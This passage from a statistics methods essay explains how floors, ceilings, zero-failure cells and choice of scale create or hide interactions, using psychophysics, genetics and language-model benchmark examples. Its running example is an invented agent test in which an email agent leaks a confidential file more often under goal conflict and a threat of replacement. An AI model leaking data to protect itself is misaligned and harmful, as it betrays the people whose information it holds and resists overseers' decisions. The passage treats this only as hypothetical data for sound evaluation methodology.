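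If the floor is known, an analyst can subtract it from accuracy and divide by one minus the floor. Here (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75 recovers the shares of known answers, and the interaction vanishes. But a cell that scores 23% by chance gets a negative share, for which log-odds are undefined. The correction also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) splits accuracy into known and guessed answers in the same way to calculate how well agreement between a model's answers could predict their correctness. It points out that partial knowledge makes the share of fully known answers lower than this split implies. For example, a model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time.

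Tests of misbehaviour also have a floor if the grader (the person or program that decides whether a run counts as a failure) wrongly flags some clean runs. Suppose the email agent truly fails in 0.1% of runs at baseline, 1% under either pressure alone and 9.25% under both. Each pressure multiplies the odds by about 10, so there is no interaction in log-odds. If the grader catches every real failure but also flags 2% of clean runs, the measured rates are 2.1%, 3.0%, 3.0% and 11.1%, with a log-odds interaction of +1.04. The false positives hide most of the effect of each pressure alone but add proportionally little to the rate under both, so the failure looks much more like a conjunction than it is.

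A ceiling below 100% has the opposite effect. If 5% of runs crash or time out before the agent can do anything, the failure rate can't exceed 95%. Latent values of 0, 2, 2 and 4 would then produce rates of 47.5%, 83.7%, 83.7% and 93.3%, which give a false log-odds interaction of −0.74.

Researchers in psychophysics, who measure how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, build both limits into their curves. In the notation of Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function II*, the observed rate is

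γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F,

where F is a curve that runs from 0 to 1, γ is the guess rate and λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus. In forced-choice tasks they usually fix γ at the chance level. The same formula describes the grader if γ is the share of clean runs it flags and λ is the share of real failures it misses.

*Fitting the psychometric function* warns that researchers often set these limits to default values without checking them, and that a wrong value can bias the quantity of interest by an unknown amount. Prins tried estimating the limits along with the rest of the curve and still found systematic biases. A tester of AI agents can often measure the limits directly. If the mailbox contains no confidential file, the agent cannot leak one, so every leak the grader reports in that condition is a false positive. The tester can also read a random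 sample of runs by hand to estimate how many failures the grader misses. Both checks should cover every cell, because a grader that makes more mistakes under one pressure than another creates a different floor or ceiling for each.

### Cells with no failures

Suppose the experimenter runs the email agent 200 times in each cell and counts 0 failures at baseline, 0 under each pressure alone and 12 under both. On the rate scale, the contrast is 6 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, it is undefined, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity and the contrast adds one such term and subtracts two.

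The usual fix is to add a small constant to the number of failures and to the number of clean runs in each cell. Adding 0.5 gives a log-odds interaction of 3.3, while adding 0.05 gives 5.5. Each tenfold cut in the constant adds about 2.3, without limit, so the analyst's choice of constant determines the size of the interaction.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem, because many trials record no deaths or no side effects in one group, but they have not agreed on which constant to add. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* lists three widely used suggestions, including 0.5. According to *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, adding 0.5 makes it possible to calculate an odds ratio, but researchers do not generally use it to correct bias.

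Another rule is to add one divided by the size of the opposite treatment group. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* uses this rule for trials with no events in either group, on the grounds that it performs better than adding 0.5, especially when the groups differ in size. For two groups of 200 runs, the constant would be 0.005, and the agent's interaction would rise to 7.8.

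Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* reports very similar results with other constants in two of its examples, including one on antibiotics against rheumatic fever. But those analyses combined several trials, some of which had events. In a third, extreme example, on heparin to prevent pulmonary embolism, no trial had events in both groups, and a statistically significant benefit disappeared when the analysts used the group-size rule to include the trials without any events. The agent's table is more like the heparin example because three of its four cells are empty.

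The interaction of 3.3 has a standard error of about 2.5, and the interaction of 5.5 has one of about 7.8, so neither is significant. This uncertainty is warranted, because rare failures can produce this pattern even when the pressures add in log-odds, as in the earlier example with three pressures. True rates of 0.01%, 0.25%, 0.25% and 5.9%, for instance, have no interaction in log-odds. With these rates, the first three cells would all have no failures in 36% of experiments of this size, and the last would have about 12 failures on average.

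The conclusion about rates is much firmer. A true rate above about 1.5% would be unlikely to produce zero failures in 200 runs. Even if both single pressures had that rate and the baseline were zero, additive effects would predict 3% for the last cell, or 6 failures rather than the 12 observed. The experimenter can therefore claim synergy in rates but should not report a log-odds interaction. To draw any conclusion about log-odds, the experimenter needs many more runs in the empty cells, or scenarios provocative enough to produce some failures in every cell. Exact ties at the floor also weaken any argument based on the order of the cells.

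### Removing saturated models

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) checked an interaction by removing results near the ceiling. The study examined what determines how well a language model's mathematical ability carries over from one language to another. Native speakers translated and checked 100 templates for school-level word problems in 15 languages. The researchers varied the names and numbers to produce 20 versions of each template in each language, or 30,000 problems. They tested 46 models on these problems, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two.

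Their analysis is a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each template, language, model and model family, so its interactions are in log-odds. Accuracy was higher for larger models and for languages with more text on the web. The interaction between these two factors had a coefficient of −0.265, so the gap between languages with much and little web text was smaller for larger models. They suggest that a developer who wants to narrow the gap could use a larger model.

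A ceiling effect is an obvious alternative explanation. A quarter of the 690 model-language combinations had accuracy above 90%. With reasoning mode on, increasing Qwen3.5's size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised its score from 97.5% to 98.0% in English and from 66.2% to 90.2% in Marathi.

A logit already allows for a ceiling at 100%, so saturation threatens this analysis mainly if the real ceiling is lower. It may be lower in English, where seven of the strongest results, from models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, lie between 97.4% and 98.0%. If the ceiling is 100%, the larger Qwen3.5 model scores higher than the smaller one by 0.23 in log-odds in English and 1.55 in Marathi. If it is 98.5%, the differences are 0.70 and 1.67. If it is 98.1%, they are 1.80 and 1.71, and the interaction disappears. This comparison covers only two models in two languages, and each score has a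 sampling error of about 2 points, but it shows that an interaction can depend heavily on the assumed ceiling, which nobody has measured.

Lapses could also lower the ceiling by different amounts in different languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues asked models to put the final answer in a marked box, and counted an answer as wrong if their program could not read it. Models followed this format in 94.5% of cases in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. The researchers argue that following the format is part of the task. That is reasonable for a measure of usefulness, but part of the language gap may then reflect formatting rather than mathematics.

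To test the ceiling explanation, Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated the regression on smaller sets of results:

| Results kept | Models | Results above 90% | Interaction of language resources and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
| Results at or below 90% | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |
| Models below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Models below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |

They conclude that the ceiling inflated the original estimate by a quarter to a third and that the rest is genuine.

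They don't rely on the second row, because dropping results for being high selects on the outcome. Suppose, for example, that the true rates in four cells are 50%, 75%, 75% and 90%, with no interaction in log-odds, and the analyst drops any cell that comes out above 90%. With 100 runs per cell, the last cell comes out at 90% or lower, and is kept, in 55% of experiments. Its average in those experiments is about 88%, which creates an interaction of roughly −0.2 in log-odds.

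Removing whole models is better, but it still selects on the outcome, because the English scores are part of the data. A large model stays in the smallest set only if its English is unusually weak for its size. The only models with more than 13 billion parameters that stayed were EuroLLM-22B, which scored 63.0% in English, and Apertus-70B, which scored 22.7% in English but averaged 58.5% in the other 14 languages. English has the most web text, so keeping large models only when their English is poor makes the language gap look smaller among large models, which is the interaction being tested. The set keeps the full range of sizes, as the researchers say, but its upper end consists of two unusual models. A regression without them would be a stronger test.

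The estimate that a quarter to a third of the interaction is artificial is also imprecise. The p-value for −0.188 implies a 95% interval from about −0.27 to −0.10, which includes the original −0.265. The check makes it less likely that the ceiling explains the whole interaction, but it can't show how much of it is artificial. To remove saturated cells without this bias, an analyst can use half of the runs to decide which cells to drop and the other half to estimate the interaction.

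### Calculating what the curve alone would produce

Another check, which keeps all the data, is to estimate how large an interaction in rates the curve would create if the latent effects were additive. The analyst fits a model without a product term, uses it to predict the rate in every cell and calculates the contrast from the predictions. The analyst then compares the observed contrast with this predicted one instead of with zero.

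For small effects there is a shortcut. If two factors add a and b to the log-odds, and p is the rate in the middle of the four cells, a logistic curve alone produces a contrast of about

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × a × b.

This is zero at 50%, positive below it and negative above it. Its magnitude is largest at rates of about 21% and 79%, where two effects of 0.5 each create a contrast of 2.4 points.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, report such a benchmark next to their results. They studied why language models fail at questions about long documents. They collected 6,550 questions from existing tests, about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and four models answered each question three times. They measured the length of the text and three other properties of each question. Evidence scope is the share of the text that contains the necessary evidence. Evidence dispersion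 is how widely that evidence is scattered, and reasoning depth is the number of steps that depend on one another.

They asked whether length lowers the score more when one of these properties is high. They used a logistic regression to predict how much the score drops between a fairly short and a fairly long text (the 25th and 75th percentiles of length for the same task). They did this for questions low on the property and for questions high on it, and took the difference. They then repeated the calculation with a model that has no product terms.

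| Property | Extra drop in points when the property is high | Extra drop from the curve alone | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.070 |
| Evidence dispersion | −0.88 | −0.10 | −0.059 |
| Reasoning depth | −0.66 | −0.13 | −0.028 |

The curve alone produces between a tenth and a fifth of each difference. It contributes so little because scores averaged about 85%, and length and scope each moved them by only about 2 points. With these values, the shortcut gives a contrast of roughly −0.2. For scope and dispersion, the log-odds interactions are also statistically significant, so the two scales give the same result. For reasoning depth, both confidence intervals include zero.

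Subtracting the third column from the second does not give the true interaction because, as Qin and colleagues point out, the two columns come from separately fitted models. They also split the questions at the median length and the median of each property, then compared average scores without a regression. That guards against a regression that fits badly, but a difference between average scores still includes whatever the curve contributes.

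The benchmark depends on the assumed curve, which here has limits of 0% and 100%. Qin and colleagues lowered one possible floor by excluding questions that a model could answer without seeing the text. Their additive model still fits imperfectly, as questions with a predicted score of 68% actually averaged 73%. An error of 5 points in one part of the range is a reason to be cautious about interactions of less than one point. The questions also come from existing tests, so those with scattered evidence may differ from the others in ways that nobody measured. The researchers therefore describe their results as associations and suggest changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and the reasoning fixed.

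## Testing whether any rescaling could remove the interaction

An experimenter who can't justify choosing one scale can test whether the interaction appears on all of them. The test uses only the order of the cells' failure rates, which no strictly increasing rescaling can change. If no set of additive effects could produce that order, no such rescaling can remove the interaction.

### Two factors with two levels

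Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered researchers who know only that the rate they measure rises with the latent tendency. He concluded that they can interpret just one kind of interaction, the crossover, in which the direction of one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. Another invented version of the email test contains a crossover:

| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
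|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 30% | 95% |
| Goal conflict | 45% | 82% |

Goal conflict raises the failure rate by 15 points without the threat and lowers it by 13 points with the threat. No increasing rescaling can remove this interaction, because it would have to make the two effects equal, and any increasing scale keeps the first positive and the second negative. The interaction contrast is −28 points in rates and −2.07 in log-odds, and it is negative on every other increasing scale too.

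If neither factor's effect changes direction, there is always a rescaling that removes the interaction. In the report's first table, the rates were 4% with neither pressure, 20% with goal conflict alone, 40% with the threat alone and 80% with both. Converting these rates to 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order, and on that scale goal conflict always adds 1 and the threat always adds 2.

Loftus's test requires two graphs. With goal conflict on the horizontal axis and one line for each level of threat, the lines for the new table run from 30% to 45% and from 95% to 82%, and they do not cross. With threat on the horizontal axis and one line for each level of goal conflict, the lines run from 30% to 95% and from 45% to 82%, and they cross. An analyst who drew only the first graph would wrongly call the interaction removable.

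Simple arithmetic can replace the graphs. Garcia Marques et al. (2014) apply the distinction between removable and non-removable interactions to the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis. Such an analysis has three effects, two main effects and an interaction, and each compares the sum of two cells with the sum of the other two. Call the four rates w, x, y and z, from highest to lowest. The three comparisons are

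- (w + x) − (y + z), which is always positive;
- (w + y) − (x + z) = (w − x) + (y − z), which is also always positive;
- (w + z) − (x + y) = (w − x) − (y − z), which can have either sign.

The last comparison is always the smallest in absolute value. It is the difference between two gaps, so a rescaling that stretches one gap can reverse the sign of the difference. An interaction is therefore removable if it is smaller than both main effects, but not if it is larger than at least one of them. In the new table, the comparisons are 102 points for the threat, −28 for the interaction and +2 for goal conflict, so the main effect of goal conflict is the one that depends on the scale. Averaged over the two levels of threat, goal conflict raises the failure rate by 1 point but lowers the log-odds by 0.39.

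### Ties

Loftus counts lines that touch as a crossover. Suppose the agent fails in 20% of runs without the threat, whether or not there is a goal conflict. With the threat, it fails in 35% of runs without a goal conflict and 60% with one. For the effects to be additive, the goal conflict would have to make the same difference with and without the threat. Any increasing rescaling keeps the two 20% rates equal and the 35% and 60% rates unequal, so none can remove this interaction.

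Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline non-removable and class them separately. The interaction is non-removable only if two true rates are exactly equal, and a non-significant difference between them does not establish that. If the true rates without the threat were 20% and 21%, the interaction would be removable. Without the separate class, an experimenter could also manufacture a non-removable interaction by including a condition so easy or so hard that nothing makes a difference there. The email agent with no failures in three cells and 12 in the fourth is one such case. Its tied zeros formally rule out additivity, even though true rates that are additive in log-odds could easily have produced them. Loftus's argument assumes that no true rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

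Ties away from the limits are more informative, and an experimenter can create them. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend a procedure called matching. To find out whether older people forget faster, researchers first give each person enough study time to recall, say, half of a list after an hour, and then vary the delay. To compare how strongly a threat affects two language models, a tester could adjust each model's scenario until both fail in 20% of runs, and then add the threat. Starting the model that seems more sensitive at a slightly lower failure rate than the other is even better. If the threat then raises its failure rate above the other's, the result is a crossover, which doesn't depend on an exact tie.

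Few researchers seem to make these distinctions. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed graphs of invented experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised the removable interaction. In the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, of which four were non-removable. Most of the others were borderline. For 31 of the 66, the articles reported too few tests to classify the interaction without judging from a graph.

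### When the shape of the curve is partly known

Loftus showed that an experimenter can interpret more interactions by knowing which way the curve bends, even without knowing its formula, provided that it bends in only one direction. An S-shaped curve bends both ways, so knowing that the curve is S-shaped generally allows no more conclusions than not knowing its shape.

The lower half of a logistic or normal curve gets steadily steeper as the latent tendency rises. Suppose all four rates are below 50%, for example 10% with neither pressure, 25% with each pressure alone and 38% with both. The first pressure adds 15 points and the second adds 13, so the contrast is −2 points. Because the curve is steeper at higher rates, equal latent effects would have made the second increase larger than the first. The pressures must therefore weaken each other's effect on the latent tendency. The contrast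 is −0.49 in log-odds and −0.24 on the probit scale. The order of the four rates alone would not have justified this conclusion, because each pressure raises the rate whether or not the other is present.

By the same reasoning, effects that add exactly in rates below 50% also imply a negative latent interaction. A positive contrast in rates below 50% doesn't determine the sign of the latent interaction, because the curve alone could have produced it. Above 50% the signs are reversed, so effects that add exactly or amplify each other in rates imply a positive latent interaction. A tester who finds synergy among rare failures therefore needs to know more about the curve to tell whether there is a latent interaction, whereas antagonism among rare failures is enough to imply a negative one.

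### Three levels per factor

With three or more levels of both factors, an interaction can be non-removable even though no lines cross. SchemeArena, for example, has three levels of hints and three of monitoring. The relevant test comes from conjoint measurement, a branch of measurement theory that asks when the order of combined effects is compatible with adding them up. Loftus illustrated it with two tables of invented response probabilities, which can just as well stand for failure rates. They differ only in the bottom right cell:

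| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 or 0.55 |

In both versions, the rates rise from left to right in every row and from bottom to top in every column. No lines touch or cross in either graph, and for any two rows and two columns, some rescaling would make the rates additive.

Now suppose that one scale makes the whole table additive, so that each cell is the sum of a row value and a column value. Cell rb is higher than qc, so r + b > q + c. Cell qa is higher than pb, so q + a > p + b. Adding these inequalities gives

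r + b + q + a > q + c + p + b,

and b and q appear on both sides. Cancelling them leaves r + a > p + c, so cell ra must be higher than pc. This condition is called double cancellation. With 0.40 in the last cell it holds, because 0.50 is more than 0.40. With 0.55 it fails, and no increasing rescaling can make the table additive.

For the version with 0.40, some values do work. For example, columns a, b and c can add 0, 2 and 3, and rows p, q and r can add 0, 4 and 6. The nine sums then have the same order as the nine rates, including the tie between ra and qb at 0.50.

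The contradiction in the other version involves all three rows and all three columns, so checking a graph only for crossing lines can't reveal it. Larger tables have a separate test for every choice of three rows and three columns, which makes 16 tests for a table with four of each. If a table fails any of these tests, no rescaling can remove the interaction.

A computer can check a design of any size. The analyst gives each level an unknown value, writes an inequality for each pair of neighbouring cells in the order, and uses linear programming to find out whether any values satisfy all the inequalities. If SchemeArena's goal and pressure factors each have two levels, its 36 cells give 35 inequalities in six unknowns, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second.

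### Three or more factors with two levels

Geneticists face a similar problem, because they often know which variant of an organism grows faster but not by how much. A mutation, like a pressure in a prompt, is either present or absent. In *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017) worked out which rankings of the variants by growth guarantee an interaction among all the mutations.

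Suppose the email test has a third factor, a tight deadline. In the cell labels below, the digits stand for goal conflict, threat and deadline, and 1 means the factor is active. The analyst lists the eight cells from the highest failure rate to the lowest and marks each cell e if it has an even number of active factors or o if it has an odd number. The last column shows the running count of e's minus o's.

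| Cell | Failure rate | Letter | Lead of e over o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 62% | e | 1 |
| 111 | 55% | o | 0 |
| 101 | 48% | e | 1 |
| 011 | 40% | e | 2 |
| 100 | 22% | o | 1 |
| 010 | 15% | o | 0 |
| 000 | 6% | e | 1 |
| 001 | 3% | o | 0 |

The letters form the sequence eoeeooeo, in which the o's never outnumber the e's at any point when counted from the left. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Dyck word, and the best-known example is a string of correctly matched brackets. Crona and colleagues proved that an order forces a three-factor interaction exactly when its letters form a Dyck word, where either e or o can be the letter that is never outnumbered.

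The running count shows why. To find the total of the even cells minus the total of the odd cells, multiply each gap between neighbouring rates by the lead at that point and add the results:

(7 × 1) + (7 × 0) + (8 × 1) + (18 × 2) + (7 × 1) + (9 × 0) + (3 × 1) = 61 points.

A rescaling changes the sizes of the gaps but keeps them all positive, and it doesn't affect the leads. Because the lead never changes sign here, the sum can't reach zero. If the lead were positive in some places and negative in others, a rescaling could stretch a gap where the lead was negative until the sum was zero.

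The three-factor contrast, defined earlier as the odd cells minus the even cells, is −61 points here, or −3.53 in log-odds. Goal conflict and threat amplify each other without the deadline (a contrast of +31 points) and dampen each other with it (−30 points). A rescaling could remove either interaction but not both.

Eight different rates can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and 16,128 of them (40%) force a three-factor interaction. With two factors, 16 of the 24 orders force an interaction. For n factors the share is 2/(2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1), which falls to 22% for four factors and 12% for five. Lienkaemper, Lamberti and colleagues (2018), in *The geometry of partial fitness orders*, stress that an order without a Dyck word doesn't show whether the interaction is present or absent.

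Suppose each of three pressures raises an agent's failure rate whatever the other two are doing, as most testers expect. The cell with all three pressures, an o, then ranks first. A cell with one pressure must rank below both cells that add a second pressure to it, so the next two places go to cells with two pressures, which are e's. The word begins oee, so the lead has already changed sign. By the rule, some rescaling can therefore always remove the three-factor interaction, however sharply failures rise when the last pressure is added. This matters for claims that a failure needs several conditions at once.

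The same limit applies to a smaller experiment that tests only a baseline, each pressure alone and all the pressures together. If each pressure alone raises the failure rate, no result for the full combination can prove synergy on every scale. A combined failure rate lower than the rate for at least one pressure alone would prove antagonism.

### Removing one interaction or all of them

A Dyck word concerns only the highest-order interaction. Interactions between pairs of factors may remain on a scale where the three-factor contrast is zero.

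Suppose the deadline raises every rate in the crossover table, from 30% to 36%, 45% to 52%, 82% to 86% and 95% to 97%. The three-factor contrast is only 1 point. In order from the highest rate to the lowest, the eight letters are eooeeooe. This is not a Dyck word, so a rescaling can remove the three-factor interaction completely. But under any rescaling, goal conflict still raises the rate without the threat and lowers it with the threat.

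Complete additivity is a much stricter requirement. Each factor must change the rate in the same direction at every setting of the other two, and Crona and colleagues find that only 384 of the 40,320 orders meet this condition. Any two factors must also keep their ranking when the third is added. If goal conflict alone causes more failures than the threat alone, then goal conflict with a deadline must cause more failures than the threat with a deadline. Only 96 orders meet both conditions.

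The orders therefore fall into three groups. In 96 of them, some rescaling removes every interaction. In 16,128, no rescaling removes the three-factor interaction. In the other 24,096, a rescaling can remove the three-factor interaction, but at least one interaction between two factors remains on every scale. A paper that reports a "removable interaction" among three factors should state whether rescaling can remove the three-factor interaction or every interaction.

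### Allowing for sampling noise

The tests so far treat the order of the cells as known. Loftus noted that sample averages can show a crossover that is absent from the true values, or hide one that exists. Suppose the true rates are 30%, 45%, 95% and 97.3%, which are additive in log-odds. With 100 runs in each cell, the two highest rates come out in the wrong order in about 15% of experiments, so the plotted lines cross.

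The usual significance test for an interaction can't establish a crossover, because it tests only whether two effects differ. An effect of +2 points and another of −25 may differ significantly even though the first could easily be zero or negative. The analyst also has to show that one effect is positive and the other negative. In the crossover table, with 100 runs per cell, goal conflict adds 15 points in one case, with a standard error of 6.8, and subtracts 13 points in the other, with a standard error of 4.4. Each effect is more than twice its standard error, so the crossover is fairly well supported.

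For the three-factor test, Lienkaemper and colleagues show that it is enough to match each even cell with a different odd cell that has a lower rate, without knowing the complete order. In the deadline example, four comparisons are sufficient: 110 above 111, 101 above 100, 011 above 010, and 000 above 001. Their method efficiently finds such a matching, or shows that none exists, even if many pairs of cells are too close to rank. If the experimenter chooses the four pairs in advance and all four differences are significant, they establish the three-factor interaction on every increasing scale.

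The pairs also show where more data would help. With 100 runs per cell, the two middle differences, 26 and 25 points, are about four times their standard errors. The other two, 62% against 55% and 6% against 3%, are barely larger than their standard errors. If either of these reversed, the sequence would no longer be a Dyck word. With 1,000 runs in those four cells, each of the two smaller differences would be about three times its standard error.

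Crona and colleagues used this kind of check on HIV data. They ranked eight variants of the virus, covering every combination of three mutations, by how well each reproduced. The ranking gave a Dyck word, and the only swap of neighbours that could have changed that was between the unmutated virus and the variant with just the first mutation. The data gave little evidence for the order of those two, as a test of the difference between them had a p-value of 0.47. Crona and colleagues recommended new measurements of that pair, one of 28 possible comparisons.

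For designs with more cells, checking pairs by hand soon becomes impractical. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) offers a general statistical procedure for determining whether, and to what extent, an interaction is removable. The hypothesis is that the factors have additive effects on a latent quantity, and that one increasing curve of unknown shape turns this quantity into the measured outcome. Dunn and Anderson blame the slow adoption of Loftus's ideas on the earlier lack of such a procedure.

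A significant product term in a logistic regression is evidence against additivity only in log-odds, whereas evidence against the monotonic linear model is evidence against additivity on every increasing scale, including log-odds, probit and log-probability. Testing the monotonic linear model has lower power because the model allows so many curves. A result consistent with the model does not show that the effects are additive, and it doesn't identify the right curve.

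### One curve for all the cells

These tests assume that the same curve applies in every cell. If a grader misses more failures when a threat is in the mailbox, for example, the measured order may differ from the true one, and a crossover may result more from the grader's errors than from the agent's behavior.

Pooling scenarios can have the same effect. Suppose the scenarios are split evenly between two types, and the pressures add exactly in log-odds within each type. The threat adds 5 in both types. Goal conflict adds 3 in the first type and subtracts 3 in the second, where the conflicting goal may give the agent a reason to keep the file private.

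| | Neither | Goal conflict only | Threat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of scenario | 0.7% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Second type of scenario | 50.0% | 4.7% | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| Average | 25.3% | 8.3% | 74.7% | 91.7% |

Goal conflict lowers the average failure rate across the two types of scenario by 17 points without the threat and raises it by 17 points with the threat. No increasing rescaling of the averages can remove that crossover, even though neither type of scenario has any interaction in log-odds.

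Differences in the baseline alone can't produce a crossover in pooled data. If each pressure adds the same amount to the log-odds in every scenario, the average failure rate still increases with the total pressure. A rescaling can then remove the interaction in the averages, even though they are no longer additive in log-odds. Before relying on a crossover in pooled data, a tester should check whether each factor works in the same direction in every scenario.

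### When a removable interaction still matters

A removable interaction can still be useful. A reviewer of the article by Wagenmakers and colleagues objected that it is useful to know that, over a week, older people forget more of what they learned than younger people do. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed, and said they had no problem with interpreting an interaction in the observed data. They criticize only researchers who assume that the same interaction holds in the underlying process. The company that counts its leaked files can likewise rely on an interaction in failure rates.

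A well-supported theory of the process can also justify a particular scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept this but limit the conclusion to the quantities in that theory, and they doubt that a single proper scale exists. For instance, psychologists can explain response times by the speed at which evidence builds up in the brain, and two effects may add on that scale. If that speed is a curved function of how fast neurons fire, the same effects will interact when measured by firing rate.

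"Removable" is also a weak criticism, because it covers every increasing curve, including those nobody would defend. In Jadhav and colleagues' result for GPT-4o-mini, for example, the shortfall with three prompt features combined was about the same on all four usual scales, yet the order of the five success rates is compatible with additive effects. For the effects to be additive, the step from 71% (expert persona alone) to 73.2% (all three features) would have to be as large as the sum of the steps from 73.8% (plain prompt) to 79.3% (JSON alone) and from 73.8% to 82% (urgency alone). No plausible account of how a model solves programming problems would justify such a scale.

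Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on several plausible scales and checking whether the pattern holds among low, medium and high performers. An interaction that passes these checks might still disappear on another scale, but a critic would need to name that scale and explain why it is plausible.

Counting only the interactions that no rescaling could remove would also miss many real ones. Crona and colleagues examined 20 further contrasts among the eight HIV variants. The rank order of the variants determined the sign of 11. A t-test on the measured values, which assumes their logarithmic scale, found the same 11 and six more.

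## Estimating interactions after fitting the curve

Rank-order tests can show that an interaction exists on every increasing scale, but they don't measure its size. An analyst can measure it by estimating the curve from the data and looking for interactions in what the curve leaves unexplained. Fitting the curve matters most with three or more factors, because additive effects measured on the wrong scale can look like interactions among all the factors.

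### How a curve raises the interaction order

Suppose the email agent's log-odds of failing start at −4, and goal conflict, a threat of replacement and a tight deadline each add 2.

| Active factors | Log-odds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 1.8% |
| One | −2 | 11.9% |
| Two | 0 | 50.0% |
| Three | 2 | 88.1% |

There is no interaction of any order in log-odds. In failure rates, the contrast for any two factors is 50 − 11.9 − 11.9 + 1.8 = +28 points when the third is absent and 88.1 − 50 − 50 + 11.9 = 0 when it is present, so the three-factor interaction is −28 points. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error of the three-factor interaction is about 11 points, so nearly three-quarters of such experiments would find it statistically significant.

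Adding factors makes the problem worse. If four factors each add 2 to a latent tendency that starts at −5, the interaction contrasts in failure rates are +18 percentage points for two factors, +6 for three and −54 for all four, with any remaining factors absent. The four-way interaction is the largest, even though the factors do not interact in the latent tendency.

A curved function of the sum x1 + x2 + x3 behaves like a mixture of powers of that sum. The square contains products of two factors, such as x1x2, and the cube contains x1x2x3. A model that adds effects on the failure rate has no term for the curvature, so it needs product terms to reproduce it.

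Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, demonstrated this in a simulation. (Epistasis is the geneticists' word for interactions between mutations.) They gave five mutations random effects on a trait, with no interactions, and calculated the trait for all 32 combinations. They then put each value P through a saturating curve,

(1 + K)P / (1 + KP),

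with K = 2. On this curve, a mutation makes less difference when the trait is already high. An analysis that assumed additive effects found interactions up to the fourth order. One of them seemed to link mutations one, two, four and five, although the simulation contained no such link.

### Separating the curve from the interactions

Sailer and Harms proposed a remedy in four steps, and the email agent's eight cells can illustrate it.

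The analyst first estimates additive effects on the original scale by averaging each factor's effect over every combination of the others. Each factor raises the failure rate by 31.1 percentage points on average, and the mean rate over the eight cells is 34.5%. The analyst uses these numbers to calculate an additive prediction for every cell.

The second step is to plot the observed rates against the predictions:

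| Active factors | Number of cells | Additive prediction | Observed rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −12.2% | 1.8% | +14.0 |
| One | 3 | 18.9% | 11.9% | −7.0 |
| Two | 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 81.1% | 88.1% | +7.0 |

The predictions account for 94% of the variation between cells, but one prediction is negative. The differences between the observed and predicted values are positive at both ends and negative or zero in between, so the points bend away from a straight line.

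In the third step, the analyst fits an increasing curve through the points. In the fourth, the analyst uses the curve to convert the observed rates to a scale on which effects add, and estimates interactions on that scale. In this example, a smooth curve passes through the points for all eight cells, so no interactions remain after the conversion.

Scatter around the curve suggests interactions between particular factors (or sampling noise), while systematic bending suggests the wrong scale. For example, suppose the agent fails in only 5% of runs, instead of 50%, when it has a goal conflict and a threat but no deadline. After re-estimating the effects, the analyst predicts 27.5% for that combination and 7.7% for goal conflict alone. The observed rates are in the opposite order, 5% and 11.9%, so no increasing curve can pass through both points.

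Sailer and Harms used a power curve,

observed = ((additive + A)^λ − 1) / (λ × G^(λ−1)) + B,

where λ controls the bend, A and B shift the curve, and G is the geometric mean of the shifted predictions. If λ is 1, the curve is a straight line. They tested the method on simulated data that contained both saturation and real interactions. After they corrected for the curve, the effects and interactions they recovered closely matched the ones they had put in (R² = 0.928). Without the correction, the match was poor (R² = 0.242).

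A power curve bends in only one direction, so it can't fit failure rates that range from near 0% to near 100%. A tester would do better to fit an S-shaped curve to the failure counts, so that the fit accounts for the sampling error in each cell.

### What remained in seven genetic experiments

Sailer and Harms then applied the method to seven published data sets in which other researchers had reported high-order interactions. Each data set covered every combination of five or six genetic differences, and the measured traits included bacterial fitness, yeast growth and how strongly a protein binds DNA.

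Five of the seven data sets had curved scales. In three, the combined effects were smaller than the sum of the separate ones, and in two they were larger. One data set was on an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. After the correction, 6 of its 27 interactions changed sign, and two large interactions between pairs of mutations almost disappeared. The original researchers had identified both as important for how the resistance evolved. They had also converted their measurements to fitness values with an exponential distribution, and the fitted curve recovered that exponential shape.

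Estimates of high-order interactions were especially sensitive to the scale. In the DNA-binding data, the two-factor interactions estimated before and after the correction agreed closely (R² = 0.95), but the three-factor interactions agreed much less (R² = 0.43).

Even so, all seven data sets contained at least one interaction among four or more mutations that was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Interactions among three or more mutations explained between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%. Sailer and Harms had expected to explain such interactions away but could not. They caution that researchers measured and published these data sets because they found them interesting, so high-order interactions may be less common elsewhere.

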